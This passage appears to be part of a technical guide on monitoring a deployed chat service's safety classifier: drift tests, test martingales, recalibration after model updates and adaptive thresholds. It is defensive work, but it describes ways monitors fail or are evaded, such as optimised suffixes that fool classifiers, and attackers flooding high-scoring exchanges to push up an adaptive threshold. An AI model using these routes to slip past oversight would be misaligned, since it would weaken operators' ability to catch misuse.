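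Suppose people can read only 600 of a month's 17,400 alerts, and a language model judges all 17,400. The model marks 20% of the other 16,800 as real. Of the 600, it marks 19% as real and people mark 13%. With λ = 1, estimated precision is 20% + (13% − 19%) = 14%.

How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between human and automatic labels. With L human-labelled items, U others and the best λ, the variance is that of the human labels alone multiplied by

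1 − ρ² × U/(U + L)

At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the precision falls from 1.4 to 0.9 percentage points, as if people had read about 1,570 alerts instead of 600. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives how many human labels a study needs for a given supply of automatic ones. Here, a standard error of one percentage point requires about 455 human labels, compared with about 1,200 without the model.

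*PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ from the data and describes the result as essentially never worse than using human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for large samples but can fail for small ones, because λ is estimated from the same few labels. For bell-curve data, doing no worse than human labels alone requires a correlation of at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That minimum is 0.04 for 600 labels and 0.24 for 20. These figures are only a rough guide for harm labels, which are yes-or-no and often include few harmful cases.

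The method is far less useful for estimating misses than for estimating precision. Suppose an automatic reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful exchanges among the unflagged ones and wrongly marks 0.1% of the benign ones. Each day it would mark about 1,000 benign exchanges and 18 of the 20 harmful ones, so its correlation with the truth would be only 0.13, and using it would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 2%. And if the human sample contains no misses, it gives no information about how many the automatic reviewer fails to mark. Such a reviewer is better used to choose what people read. They can check all 1,018 marked exchanges and a random sample of the rest.

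Whichever method the operator uses, repeating it every week creates more chances for a false alarm. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python package glide, simulates a chatbot that invents facts in 28% of conversations and sets the alarm limit at 30%. Each week a model judges 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. The true rate never changes, but in four of the 50 weeks the entire confidence interval is above the limit.

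## Detecting that the scores have drifted

Small changes in the scores can greatly change the FPR of a threshold in the far tail. Suppose benign log-odds are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that an FPR of 0.05% requires a threshold of 3.29. If every score then rises by 0.3, the FPR becomes 0.14%, and the invented service has about 1,390 false alarms a day instead of 500. A rise of 0.5 gives 0.26%, as in the earlier comparison of curated prompts with live traffic. The FPR also reaches 0.14% if the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows by 10%, although a histogram of the scores would look almost the same.

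Drift tests compare recent scores with a reference set of older ones and raise a drift alarm when the two differ too much. A drift alarm applies to the whole stream of scores, unlike an alert, which applies to one exchange. The most popular tests measure change across the whole distribution, so they are weak at detecting changes in the tail.

### Whole-distribution tests and tail counts

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

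D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)| over all x

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If n new scores and m reference scores are independent and come from the same distribution, D exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) about 5% of the time.

The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, divides the scale into bins, usually ten that each hold a tenth of the reference scores. With e_i for the share of reference scores in bin i and a_i for the share of new ones,

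PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i/e_i)

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 counts as drift.

An operator can also count how many new scores exceed a few high quantiles of the reference set, such as the 99th and 99.9th percentiles and the alert threshold. The table shows how each measure responds to changes in the normal log-odds from the example.

| Change in benign log-odds | D | PSI | Share above old 99th percentile | Share above threshold |
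|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| All scores rise by 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 2.1% | 0.14% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.4% | 0.26% |
| Standard deviation grows by 10% | 0.023 | 0.012 | 1.7% | 0.14% |
| Twice as many scores in the top 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1.1% | 0.10% |

The usual PSI limit of 0.2 would miss a shift that almost triples the number of false alarms. In the last row, false alarms double, but the KS statistic D is only 0.001. The KS test would usually miss this change even when comparing two days of a million scores each, because its 5% limit is then 0.0019. But the number of scores above the original 99.9th percentile would rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a day.

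With so much data, the KS test also flags changes that don't matter. A D of 0.0019 corresponds to a rise of about 0.005 in every score, which adds around nine false alarms a day. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered in practice. It is better to decide first how large a change would matter, such as a 50% rise in false alarms, and then choose the test and its limit to match.

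Lower quantiles are useful for detecting drift when scores are scarce. Only five of 10,000 benign scores should exceed the 99.95th percentile, and ten or more will do so by chance about 3% of the time. About 100 should exceed the 99th percentile, so a rise to 210 would be too large to be chance. The limits for flagging drift should be based on how much the counts vary between ordinary days, and it is fairer to compare a Monday with earlier Mondays than with other days of the week.

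### Charts that accumulate small changes

Each day's count may look normal even though the average has risen. Two charts from industrial quality control solve this by combining days. Let x_t be the count on day t minus its usual mean, divided by its usual standard deviation. The cumulative sum chart, CUSUM, tracks

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The exponentially weighted moving average, EWMA, tracks

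E_t = λ × x_t + (1 − λ) × E_(t−1)

so each day has slightly less influence than the next. With independent days, the standard deviation of E_t settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 0.16 for λ = 0.05, and the operator can set the limit at about three times that.

Suppose the example service averages 580 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 40, and the average rises to 620. A fixed limit of 700, three standard deviations above the old mean, takes about 44 days on average to detect the rise and gives a false alarm about every 740 days. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 10 days and gives a false alarm about every 940 days.

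Both charts also work on individual scores. Then x_t can be the normal quantile that matches the score's rank in the reference set, which keeps a few extreme scores from dominating. Alternatively, x_t can be 1 if the score is above a high quantile and 0 otherwise, again centred and scaled.

Leong compared these charts with a KS test in a simulation where a fixed share of the scores came from a shifted distribution. The KS test, using the latest 100 scores, needed a share of 20% to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM and EWMA needed only 4%, but took more than 900 scores to detect the change. The charts had an advantage because they started exactly when the shift began, and the shifted scores came from a fitted curve instead of real exchanges. Even 4% is 400 times the invented service's base rate, so these results give no reason to expect that an operator would notice a tenfold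 rise in misuse from the overall score distribution. Counting scores near the threshold is much more likely to reveal it.

### The cost of testing every day

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on about one in 20 days when the scores haven't drifted. Over 30 such days, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. An operator who checks three quantiles for each of 20 kinds of traffic runs 60 tests a day and should expect about three false alarms, enough that teams soon stop investigating them.

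The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in 30 days, each daily test uses a significance level of 0.17%. But monitoring continues after 30 days, and at that level the chance of a false alarm within a year is still 46%. The correction also makes real drift harder to detect.

Singh (2026), in the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days with no drift. Each day's data was a new random batch of census records with 14 variables. Averaged over five runs, PSI with ten bins and the usual limit of 0.2 raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100, on 12.2 with 150 and on 1.6 with 200. The KS test raised alarms on 0.2 to 0.4 days at the same batch sizes.

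PSI is unreliable on small batches because random variation alone makes it positive. Without drift, its average is roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) for B bins, n new scores and m reference scores. With ten bins, 50 new scores and a very large reference set, that is 0.18, which is almost at the limit. This average depends on the number of scores and bins, not on what the scores measure, so the problem should also affect monitoring scores. It matters most for operators who divide their traffic into small groups.

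The evidence on the Bonferroni correction is weaker. Singh concludes that it substantially reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show the same counts with and without it at every batch size. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test raised alarms on as many as 90% of the drifted days. MMD, a kernel-based test, detected almost none of the shifts at its default settings, so a low false-alarm rate is not enough to make a drift test good.

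Another way to allow for repeated testing is to run the procedure on many stretches of unchanged traffic, record the highest value of D in each, and set the limit at a high percentile of these values. The limit then applies to a whole stretch instead of a single test, and it accounts for the overlap between successive windows of scores.

### Test martingales

Test martingales let an operator check for drift after every score while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each score arrives, bets that its conformal p-value will be low. If nothing has changed, the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average, so a growing balance is evidence of drift.

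One common bet multiplies the wealth by

κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

At κ = 0.5, a p-value of 1% multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 25% leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 100% halves it. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected wealth after the next score equals the current wealth, which makes the wealth a martingale.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often such a process can mislead:

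P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To sketch the proof, suppose the operator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches c. The expected final wealth is then at least c times the probability of reaching c. Since a fair game cannot raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1, that probability is at most 1/c. An operator who raises a drift alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

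The size of the bet determines how fast the wealth grows. If all the normal log-odds rise by 0.5, betting with κ = 0.5 increases the wealth by about 7% per score, so the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 65 scores. If they rise by only 0.3, the same bet loses about 4% per score, while a more cautious bet with κ = 0.77 gains about 4%. Operators who don't know how large the drift will be can divide the wealth among many values of κ.

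Bets can also target the tail. Suppose the wealth doubles whenever a score is in the top 0.1% of the reference scores and otherwise falls by about 0.1%. If twice as many scores as usual are in that range, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 12,000 scores. The invented service produces that many in 17 minutes, whereas the KS test could miss the same change even with a full day of scores.

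The first of two practical problems is that wealth shrinks while the scores are not drifting. With κ = 0.5, it falls by about 18% per score, so after 100 scores without drift it is about four billionths of its starting value. A drift then has to make up that loss before it can trigger an alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes software that avoids this by mixing in bets that start later, while preserving the limit on false alarms.

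The other problem is that the 99.9th percentile of 10,000 reference scores is only an estimate. By chance, the true share of benign traffic above it could be 0.15% instead of 0.1%, and the tail bet would then make money even without drift. There is about a 9% chance that the error is large enough to make a false alarm inevitable. The textbook method avoids this by adding every new score to the reference set, but then slow drift enters the reference too. Leong kept the reference fixed and did not claim a proven limit on false alarms over long periods.

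In Leong's tests, a version that starts a new bet at every score raised false alarms on at most 1% of unchanged streams for each of four safety classifiers, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the KS test. But it detected fewer changes on some classifiers. When a fifth of the scores came from a shifted distribution, it detected the change in 13% of Llama Guard streams, while the KS test detected it in 97%.

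### When the guarantee fails

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if scores that haven't drifted are exchangeable. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured how much this matters by using a test martingale to monitor the errors of forecasting models that kept adjusting to new data. The martingale raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores, but in all 135 runs on five real data streams, where the inequality would have allowed alarms in about seven.

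Drift in the real streams may explain some of the alarms, but not all of them. When Han and Qu fed the full system artificial data with no drift, it still raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's scores were therefore not exchangeable, although the test did not identify which part of the system was responsible. Chat traffic differs from forecasting data, but it also breaks exchangeability when a user sends forty similar messages or topics follow a daily cycle. Before relying on the guarantee, an operator should replay several quiet weeks of scores and count the alarms.

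Han and Qu's system also responded to drift alarms automatically, and in one case the automatic response made a spike in the error about twelve times larger. It is better to use an alarm to start an investigation than to let it change a threshold automatically.

A martingale can also miss drift completely, because no test on scores can detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of correlated measurements and moved their averages from 0 and 0 to 20 and 10, with standard deviations of 1. The new data formed a separate cluster, but the p-values stayed evenly spread because the score depended only on how well one measurement predicted the other. A much smaller move, to 2 and 2, broke that relationship and drove the martingale's wealth above 10^255.

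### Separating mild drift from harmful drift

Standard martingales respond to any change they can detect, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two martingales to tell some kinds of change apart. One is computed only from the inputs, such as patients' ages. The other measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct answers, so it needs labels.

If the input martingale detects a change, WATCH starts giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs. If the prediction martingale then stays low, the change was mild enough to adapt to. If it still raises an alarm, the inputs have moved too far from the old data. If the prediction martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale stays low, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

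On medical spending records, ordinary martingales raised alarms after a shift that had not made the predictions less reliable, while WATCH did not. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed in a harmful way, WATCH detected the change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases on three datasets. A method that tracked the errors directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803 cases. Prinster and colleagues later added a missing assumption to their main theorem, but this did not affect the experiments.

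These results are encouraging, but a chat service's monitor rarely gets labels quickly. Reviewers label alerts and a small sample of other exchanges, so the prediction martingale would receive a few hundred cases a day, most of them with high scores. WATCH also offers a weaker guarantee, a minimum for the average number of cases between false alarms. The experiments set this minimum to 20,000. At that setting, a service that tested a million scores a day could have 50 false drift alarms daily. To average no more than one false alarm every 100 days, it would need a setting of 100 million.

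### Experiments on safety classifiers and changing base rates

The most relevant experiment is Leong's, because it used classifiers that detect harmful prompts. It tested four: two small fine-tuned models, plus Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 benign prompts and then switched to 300 from one of five shifted collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English), long texts with harmful passages, public jailbreaks, and prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. Leong ran 20 random repetitions for each combination of classifier, collection and window size (100 or 200 scores), for a total of 800 runs.

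Leong used a KS test to compare the latest window of scores with the first scores in the stream, and set the alarm limit from the test's maximum values on 50 streams without a shift. A detection counted only if the test raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The test succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It raised an alarm at some point in every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or in the matching stream.

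With a window of 100, detection took about 40 prompts on average, but the delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. For Llama Guard, detection took 94 prompts on Singlish and 28 on the optimised suffixes, averaged over both window sizes. For one of the small models, it took 28 on paraphrases and 37 on the suffixes. An operator who tests drift detection on one monitor therefore can't assume the same delay for another.

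The experiment's main limitation is that the streams went from entirely benign to mostly harmful in one step. This is far easier to detect than any change the invented service would face, since even a tenfold increase in misuse there would change only 0.09% of exchanges. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the classifiers became less accurate. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passages from two thirds of the long texts, so for those the test detected only the surrounding benign text.

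In a smaller test, Leong streamed 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled one of the small classifiers. That classifier mostly scored them as safe, and a KS test on its scores detected drift in only 2 of 40 runs. The same test on Llama Guard's scores detected drift in 14 of 40. With so few prompts, these counts are only illustrative, but attacks that fool a monitor tend to receive scores similar to those of ordinary traffic.

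Varied benign traffic caused many false drift alarms. Leong combined 3,768 benign prompts from five sources, including ordinary conversations, code and creative writing, and scored them with one of the small classifiers. The KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run but barely changed in another.

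Drift tests on a model's confidence can also miss a change in the base rate. Saeed and colleagues studied language models that choose among fixed options, such as the possible topics of a news article. They made some topics much more common without altering the articles. Tests on confidence and on the model's internal representations detected this change in 0–1% of streams, because each article still resembled earlier ones and the model's confidence was as high as before.

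A chi-squared test on the predicted topics detected it in 95% of streams for a small model and 99% for a larger one. For the latest 50 predictions, it computes

χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)²/E_i

where O_i is the number of predictions of topic i and E_i is the expected number. Detection took about 36 articles. The false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, somewhat above the 5% target.

For a monitor with two labels, harmful and benign, the predicted-label test means tracking the alert rate. Fifty exchanges would be far too few at a base rate of 0.01%, but daily totals work well, because a tenfold rise in misuse more than doubles the alerts at the strict threshold. The operator should also track the suspicion score, not just the monitor's confidence, because confidence is the same for a score of 0.01 (benign) as for a score of 0.99 (harmful).

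### Why scores alone cannot explain a drift alarm

The distribution of all scores is a mixture:

f(s) = b × f_harmful(s) + (1 − b) × f_benign(s)

The operator observes only f. The same change in that curve can result from a change in the base rate b, in the scores of harmful exchanges, in the scores of benign exchanges, or in a combination of these.

Suppose alerts on the invented service rise from 580 to 1,300 a day. Harmful exchanges may have increased to 1,000 a day, giving 800 real alerts and 500 false ones. Or benign traffic may have changed and raised the FPR to 0.12%, giving 80 real alerts and 1,220 false ones. The operator should add reviewers in the first case and probably raise the threshold in the second. Two changes can also cancel out. If new ways of disguising harmful requests cut the TPR from 80% to 40% while benign drift adds 40 false alarms, the total stays at 580, so the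 alert count won't show that the monitor now misses three times as many harmful exchanges.

Solozobov demonstrated the problem on 1.37 million loans, using four measures that require no labels, including the PSI of the scores and of the applicants' data. When the outcomes of loans changed but the applicants' data did not, all four measures stayed exactly the same, because none of them uses outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can predict a model's decline with certainty without labels or further assumptions.

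A second monitor can help detect drift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks how much models disagree, because ordinary drift tests raise too many alarms about harmless changes. If two monitors used to agree on 95% of suspicious exchanges and now agree on 70%, at least one has probably become less reliable on the new traffic. Comparing them won't expose the problem if both miss the same disguised exchanges.

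### Finding the cause

The operator can investigate a drift alarm in five steps, starting with the easiest. The early steps rule out technical causes, which could otherwise waste days of reviewers' time.

To detect failed scores, the operator counts timeouts, empty replies and scores that exactly equal a default such as 0 or 1. On a hypothetical service with a million exchanges a day, failures recorded as 1 would add 1,000 alerts a day if they rose to 0.1% of exchanges.

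**Version changes.** The next step is to check the logs for changes to the monitor, its prompt, the policy, the number format and the monitored model. An outside provider may change a model without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 models from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over more than four months, they found signs of many unannounced changes, including nine across 14 models from one provider.

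These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so Chauvin and colleagues compare averages over several requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices they assumed, hourly checks cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Only 23% of the models they could reach through one large gateway return these probabilities. For the others, an operator can collect replies to a fixed set of prompts and use a KS test to compare the text, as *You've Changed* (2025) proposes.

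**Traffic mix.** The operator then compares scores within each language, prompt length, product and large customer. The overall FPR is the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by their shares of benign traffic, so it can rise even when no group's FPR changes. With the earlier FPRs of 1% for very long prompts and 0.04% for the rest, growth in very long prompts from 1% to 5% of traffic raises the overall FPR from 0.05% to 0.088%, which increases false alarms from 500 to about 880 a day. A single customer's new template can also raise the overall FPR.

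Each day, the system should rescore a fixed reference set of a few thousand saved exchanges, both benign and harmful, with many close to the threshold. The texts never change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the monitor or the model it reads. The operator should compare each exchange's score with its own earlier score, so that large differences between exchanges don't hide small changes. If the monitor's score for the same exchange varies between runs, the operator should compare averages over several runs.

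For a probe, the system has to run the saved texts through the current version of the watched model to compute new activations. If it reuses stored activations, the scores will stay the same even after a model update has ruined the probe.

If scores on the reference set are stable but live scores have moved, the traffic has changed. You can't tell from the reference set whether the new traffic is harmful, and the set contains no attacks that appeared after it was created.

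**Human review.** Finally, people read a random sample of the recent alerts. If alerts have risen from 580 to 1,300, even a sample of 20 helps show why. About 12 should be real if misuse has increased tenfold, but only about one if benign traffic has drifted.

| Alerts per day | Scores on the reference set | Reviewed alerts | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Higher | Mostly false | The monitor or the watched model changed |
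| Up | Stable | Mostly false | Benign traffic changed |
| Up | Stable | Many more real | Misuse increased |
| Down | Lower | About as precise as before, or more so | The monitor or the watched model changed |
| Flat or slightly down | Stable | Fewer real | Misuse fell, or new attacks get through |

The last row is the hardest to resolve because both explanations produce the same alerts. Reviewers have to read a sample of the exchanges that didn't trigger an alert, drawn the same way as the sample for estimating missed cases. The operator should also run newly disguised attacks through the monitor. If the new attacks score much lower than older attacks in the reference set, the fall in real alerts is not evidence that misuse has declined.

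## Adjusting the threshold after drift

The right response to drift depends on its cause. If misuse has increased, the operator should add reviewers and keep the threshold or even lower it. If attackers have learned to disguise misuse so that it scores like ordinary traffic, the operator has to change the monitor. A new threshold helps when the mix of traffic has changed, when someone has replaced the scorer or the model it monitors, or when benign scores have drifted gradually.

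### Separate thresholds for different traffic

Suppose one threshold gives the invented service an FPR of 0.02% on ordinary chat and 0.2% on coding questions. If 90% of benign traffic is chat, the overall FPR is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.038%, or about 380 false alarms a day. If that shifts to 60% chat and 40% coding, the FPR rises to 0.092%, or 920 a day, although neither group's scores have changed. Raising the single threshold would bring the total back down, but the monitor would then miss more attacks in ordinary chat, even though the extra false alarms came from coding questions.

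If each group has its own threshold, set for an FPR of 0.05%, the overall FPR stays at 0.05% even when the mix of groups changes. Each group needs its own calibration set, with at least 5,990 benign scores for 95% confidence, so a few large groups work better than dozens of small ones.

Attackers may be able to choose which group's threshold applies to them. Suppose the thresholds are log-odds of 3.29 for chat and 3.95 for coding. An attack with log-odds of 3.6 raises an alert in chat, but if the attacker adds harmless code so that it is grouped with coding, and the score stays the same, it raises no alert. The operator can test for this by adding harmless code to known attacks and checking whether they still raise alerts.

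Separate thresholds don't protect against drift within a group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested separate thresholds for each field of the tool calls that language models make. As the detector became noisier, regular recalibration kept the worst violation rate between 0.1% and 0.5%. At high noise, that was about half the rate with fixed separate thresholds. The paper suggests recalibrating when the total variation distance between old and new data nears the point where the fixed threshold would exceed its limit. That measure is too coarse for an FPR of 0.05%, so counting benign scores above the threshold is a better guide.

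### Replacing the scorer or the watched model

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds for a 1% FPR, then replaced each underlying model with a later public version without changing the probe or the threshold. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006. In one other test, the FPR fell by more than half and the TPR dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

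These errors could be larger at the lower FPR targets that big services need. In the worst case, the FPR grew at least 15-fold with a 1% target but only about fivefold with a 5% target.

To recalibrate without new labels, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 saved benign prompts through the updated model and used the 99th percentile of their scores as the new threshold. In all nine tests where they tried this, the FPR, averaged over many random splits of the data, returned to within 2% of its target. A single recalibration with 1,000 scores would still miss a 1% target by about a third in either direction. Recalibration also doesn't restore detection that the update has damaged. In one test, the TPR was 71% before the update and 63% after recalibration.

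*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers at every model update. Its classifiers read embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and they failed once simulated drift reached 1–2%. In Shire and Kim's tests with real updates, the probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost as well as before, so a new threshold was often enough. The operator can run saved attacks through the new version to find out whether a new threshold is enough or the classifier needs retraining.

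After an unplanned update, a quick check is to count how many saved benign prompts now score above the threshold. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, which covered probes at many layers, this count identified 94% of the probes whose FPR had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. It wrongly flagged 11% of the other probes.

Before a planned switch to a new version of the monitor, the operator should run both versions on the same traffic for at least a week, with only the old one raising alerts. The operator sets the new threshold from the scores the new version gives benign traffic, then has reviewers read a sample of the exchanges that only one version would flag. If those flagged only by the old version are often harmful, the new version isn't ready, even if its FPR is on target. The new version and its threshold should go live together, because even a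 short gap between the two can produce thousands of false alarms or let attacks through.

### Following gradual drift with recent scores

When benign scores drift slowly, the operator can recompute the threshold every day from a rolling window of recent benign scores. A shorter window follows the drift more closely but makes the threshold noisier.

Suppose a group of traffic has 10,000 benign exchanges a day. Their log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises by 0.01 a day. The target FPR is 0.05%.

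| Window | Scores above the threshold | Random error in the FPR | Average FPR because of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 45% | 0.052% |
| 7 days | 35 | 17% | 0.058% |
| 30 days | 150 | 8% | 0.083% |

A one-week window is a reasonable compromise here, and it covers both weekdays and weekends. The whole service has 100 times as much data, so its random error with a one-week window would be under 2%, and a longer window would be unnecessary.

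Exponential weighting gradually reduces the influence of old scores. Each score gets a weight of ρ^age, with ρ slightly below 1, and the threshold is set so that the scores above it carry 0.05% of the total weight. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) gives the memory of such a scheme as about 1/(1 − ρ) steps, so ρ = 0.9 per day means a memory of about ten days.

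Under steady drift, exponential weighting and a window work equally well. With ρ = 0.9, exponential weighting has the same random error as a 19-day window, and the average weighted score is ten days old in both. Nineteen days after a sudden change, the window contains no data from before the change, but exponential weighting still gives that data 14% of the weight. However, the threshold from a window can jump when an unusual day drops out of the window.

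Both methods need scores from benign traffic. If the operator gives them scores from all traffic because nobody has labelled it, the methods hold the alert rate constant instead of the false positive rate.

### Online quantile tracking

An even simpler method stores no past scores. The operator chooses a target alert rate a and a step size η (eta), and updates the threshold T after every exchange:

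after an alert: T rises by η(1 − a)

otherwise: T falls by ηa

With a = 0.058%, one alert raises the threshold about as much as 1,700 unflagged exchanges lower it. If the alert rate is exactly a, the average change is a × η(1 − a) − (1 − a) × ηa = 0. On average, the threshold rises when the alert rate is above a and falls when it is below.

The rule comes from gradient descent on the pinball loss, a penalty whose average is smallest when T is at the desired quantile. For a score s, the loss is (1 − a)(s − T) if s is above T, and a(T − s) otherwise. Its slope with respect to T is −(1 − a) in the first case and a in the second. Moving T against the slope by η times the slope's size gives the two updates.

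The long-run alert rate approaches the target whatever the scores do. To prove this, let A_t be 1 if exchange t raises an alert and 0 otherwise. Both updates are then T_(t+1) = T_t + η(A_t − a). Adding up n updates and rearranging gives

average of A_t − a = (T_(n+1) − T_1) / (ηn)

Suppose all scores lie between L and U, and the threshold starts in that range. An alert requires a score above the threshold, so the threshold can rise only when it is below U, and it never gets above U + η(1 − a). Once it is below L, every exchange raises an alert and pushes it back up, so it never gets below L − ηa. The threshold therefore never ends up more than U − L + η from where it started, and

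|alert rate − a| ≤ (U − L + η) / (ηn)

The proof doesn't assume exchangeability or even randomness. An attacker could choose every score and the bound would still hold.

The bound is weak over short periods, though. With log-odds between −10 and 10 and η = 0.01, it allows an error of 0.2 percentage points after a day on the invented service, more than three times the target alert rate of 0.058%. After 30 days, it allows an error of 0.007 percentage points.

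Choosing the step size η involves the same trade-off as choosing a window length. Under the normal model for log-odds, a tracker with η = 0.01 corrects most of a small shift in about 80 minutes, but random changes in the threshold make the alert rate vary by about 12%. With η = 0.001, the correction takes about 13 hours and the alert rate varies by 4%. The faster tracker would also follow the daily traffic cycle, which operators rarely want.

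A tracker that reacts to every alert is easy to manipulate. With η = 0.01, an attacker who quickly sends 200 exchanges with very high scores raises the threshold by about 2, from 3.29 to 5.29. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the strict threshold, the TPR then falls from 80% to about 12%. The threshold can fall by at most 5.8 a day, so it needs at least eight hours to come back down, although the long-run bound holds during both the attack and the recovery.

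### Adaptive conformal inference and its successors

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a closely related method for prediction ranges. It adjusts the target level used to compute the threshold from recent data, and leaves the threshold itself to follow:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the error rate the operator wants, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. For a monitor, the threshold would be the score that a share α_t of recent benign scores exceeds, and an error would be a false alarm. Each false alarm lowers α_t, which raises the threshold. The same argument as before gives a bound that needs no assumption about the data:

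|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γn)

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on share prices, using ranges meant to contain the next day's volatility 90% of the time. They plotted results for four shares on which a fixed level had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's ranges contained the volatility about 90% of the time, with no more variation than expected from chance. The method also did well on the other eight shares they examined.

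Their step size of 0.005 worked for an error rate of 10%, but it would be far too large for an FPR of 0.05%. A single false alarm would take α_t from 0.0005 to about −0.0045. A negative level means an infinite threshold, so no exchange could raise an alert until α_t returned to zero, about 1,800 exchanges later. The average FPR would still match the target, but only because the monitor would alternate between raising too many alerts and raising none.

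Adaptive conformal inference can reach the right average through errors that cancel out, without ever finding the right level. Bastani and colleagues raised this general form of the criticism in 2022, and Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss it in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. Gibbs and Candès's newer method runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It doesn't require knowing in advance how fast the data will drift, and it didn't show this kind of oscillation in their experiments.

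Later work shows the limits of adjusting only the threshold. Chrétien and colleagues combined quantile tracking with a simple forecasting model that also forgot old data. With a target of 90%, the prediction ranges contained the true value 89.2% of the time under gradual drift but only 87.6% after sudden breaks. On a short series of 731 days, the figure was 77.3%. Adapting the forecasting model mattered more than how the method computed the quantile. With a fixed model, the ranges had to be much wider to make up for its errors. The equivalent problem for a monitor is that the threshold keeps the FPR on target while the TPR falls.

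In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recompute all recent prediction errors with the current model before setting each new prediction range. This made the ranges up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. The method is efficient only for certain regression models, but monitor operators can do something similar by rescoring saved exchanges after every version change.

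None of these experiments tested error rates near 0.05%, where informative events are about 200 times rarer than at 10%.

### Late and missing labels

Adaptive conformal inference assumes that the operator learns about each error before the next step, but a monitor's operator learns whether an alert was false only after someone reviews it, perhaps a day later. Reviewers can track the FPR by reading all the alerts or a random sample of them. They don't need to label unflagged exchanges, because only an alert can be a false alarm.

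El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the case where each label arrives τ steps late. The updates then split into τ separate sequences, each updated once every τ steps. The average error rate still approaches the target, but the bound on the gap between them is τ times as large. For a target FPR of 0.05% and γ = 0.005, the bound after a million exchanges is 0.02 percentage points without delay. With a delay of 1,000 exchanges, or about a minute and a half on the invented service, it is 20 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

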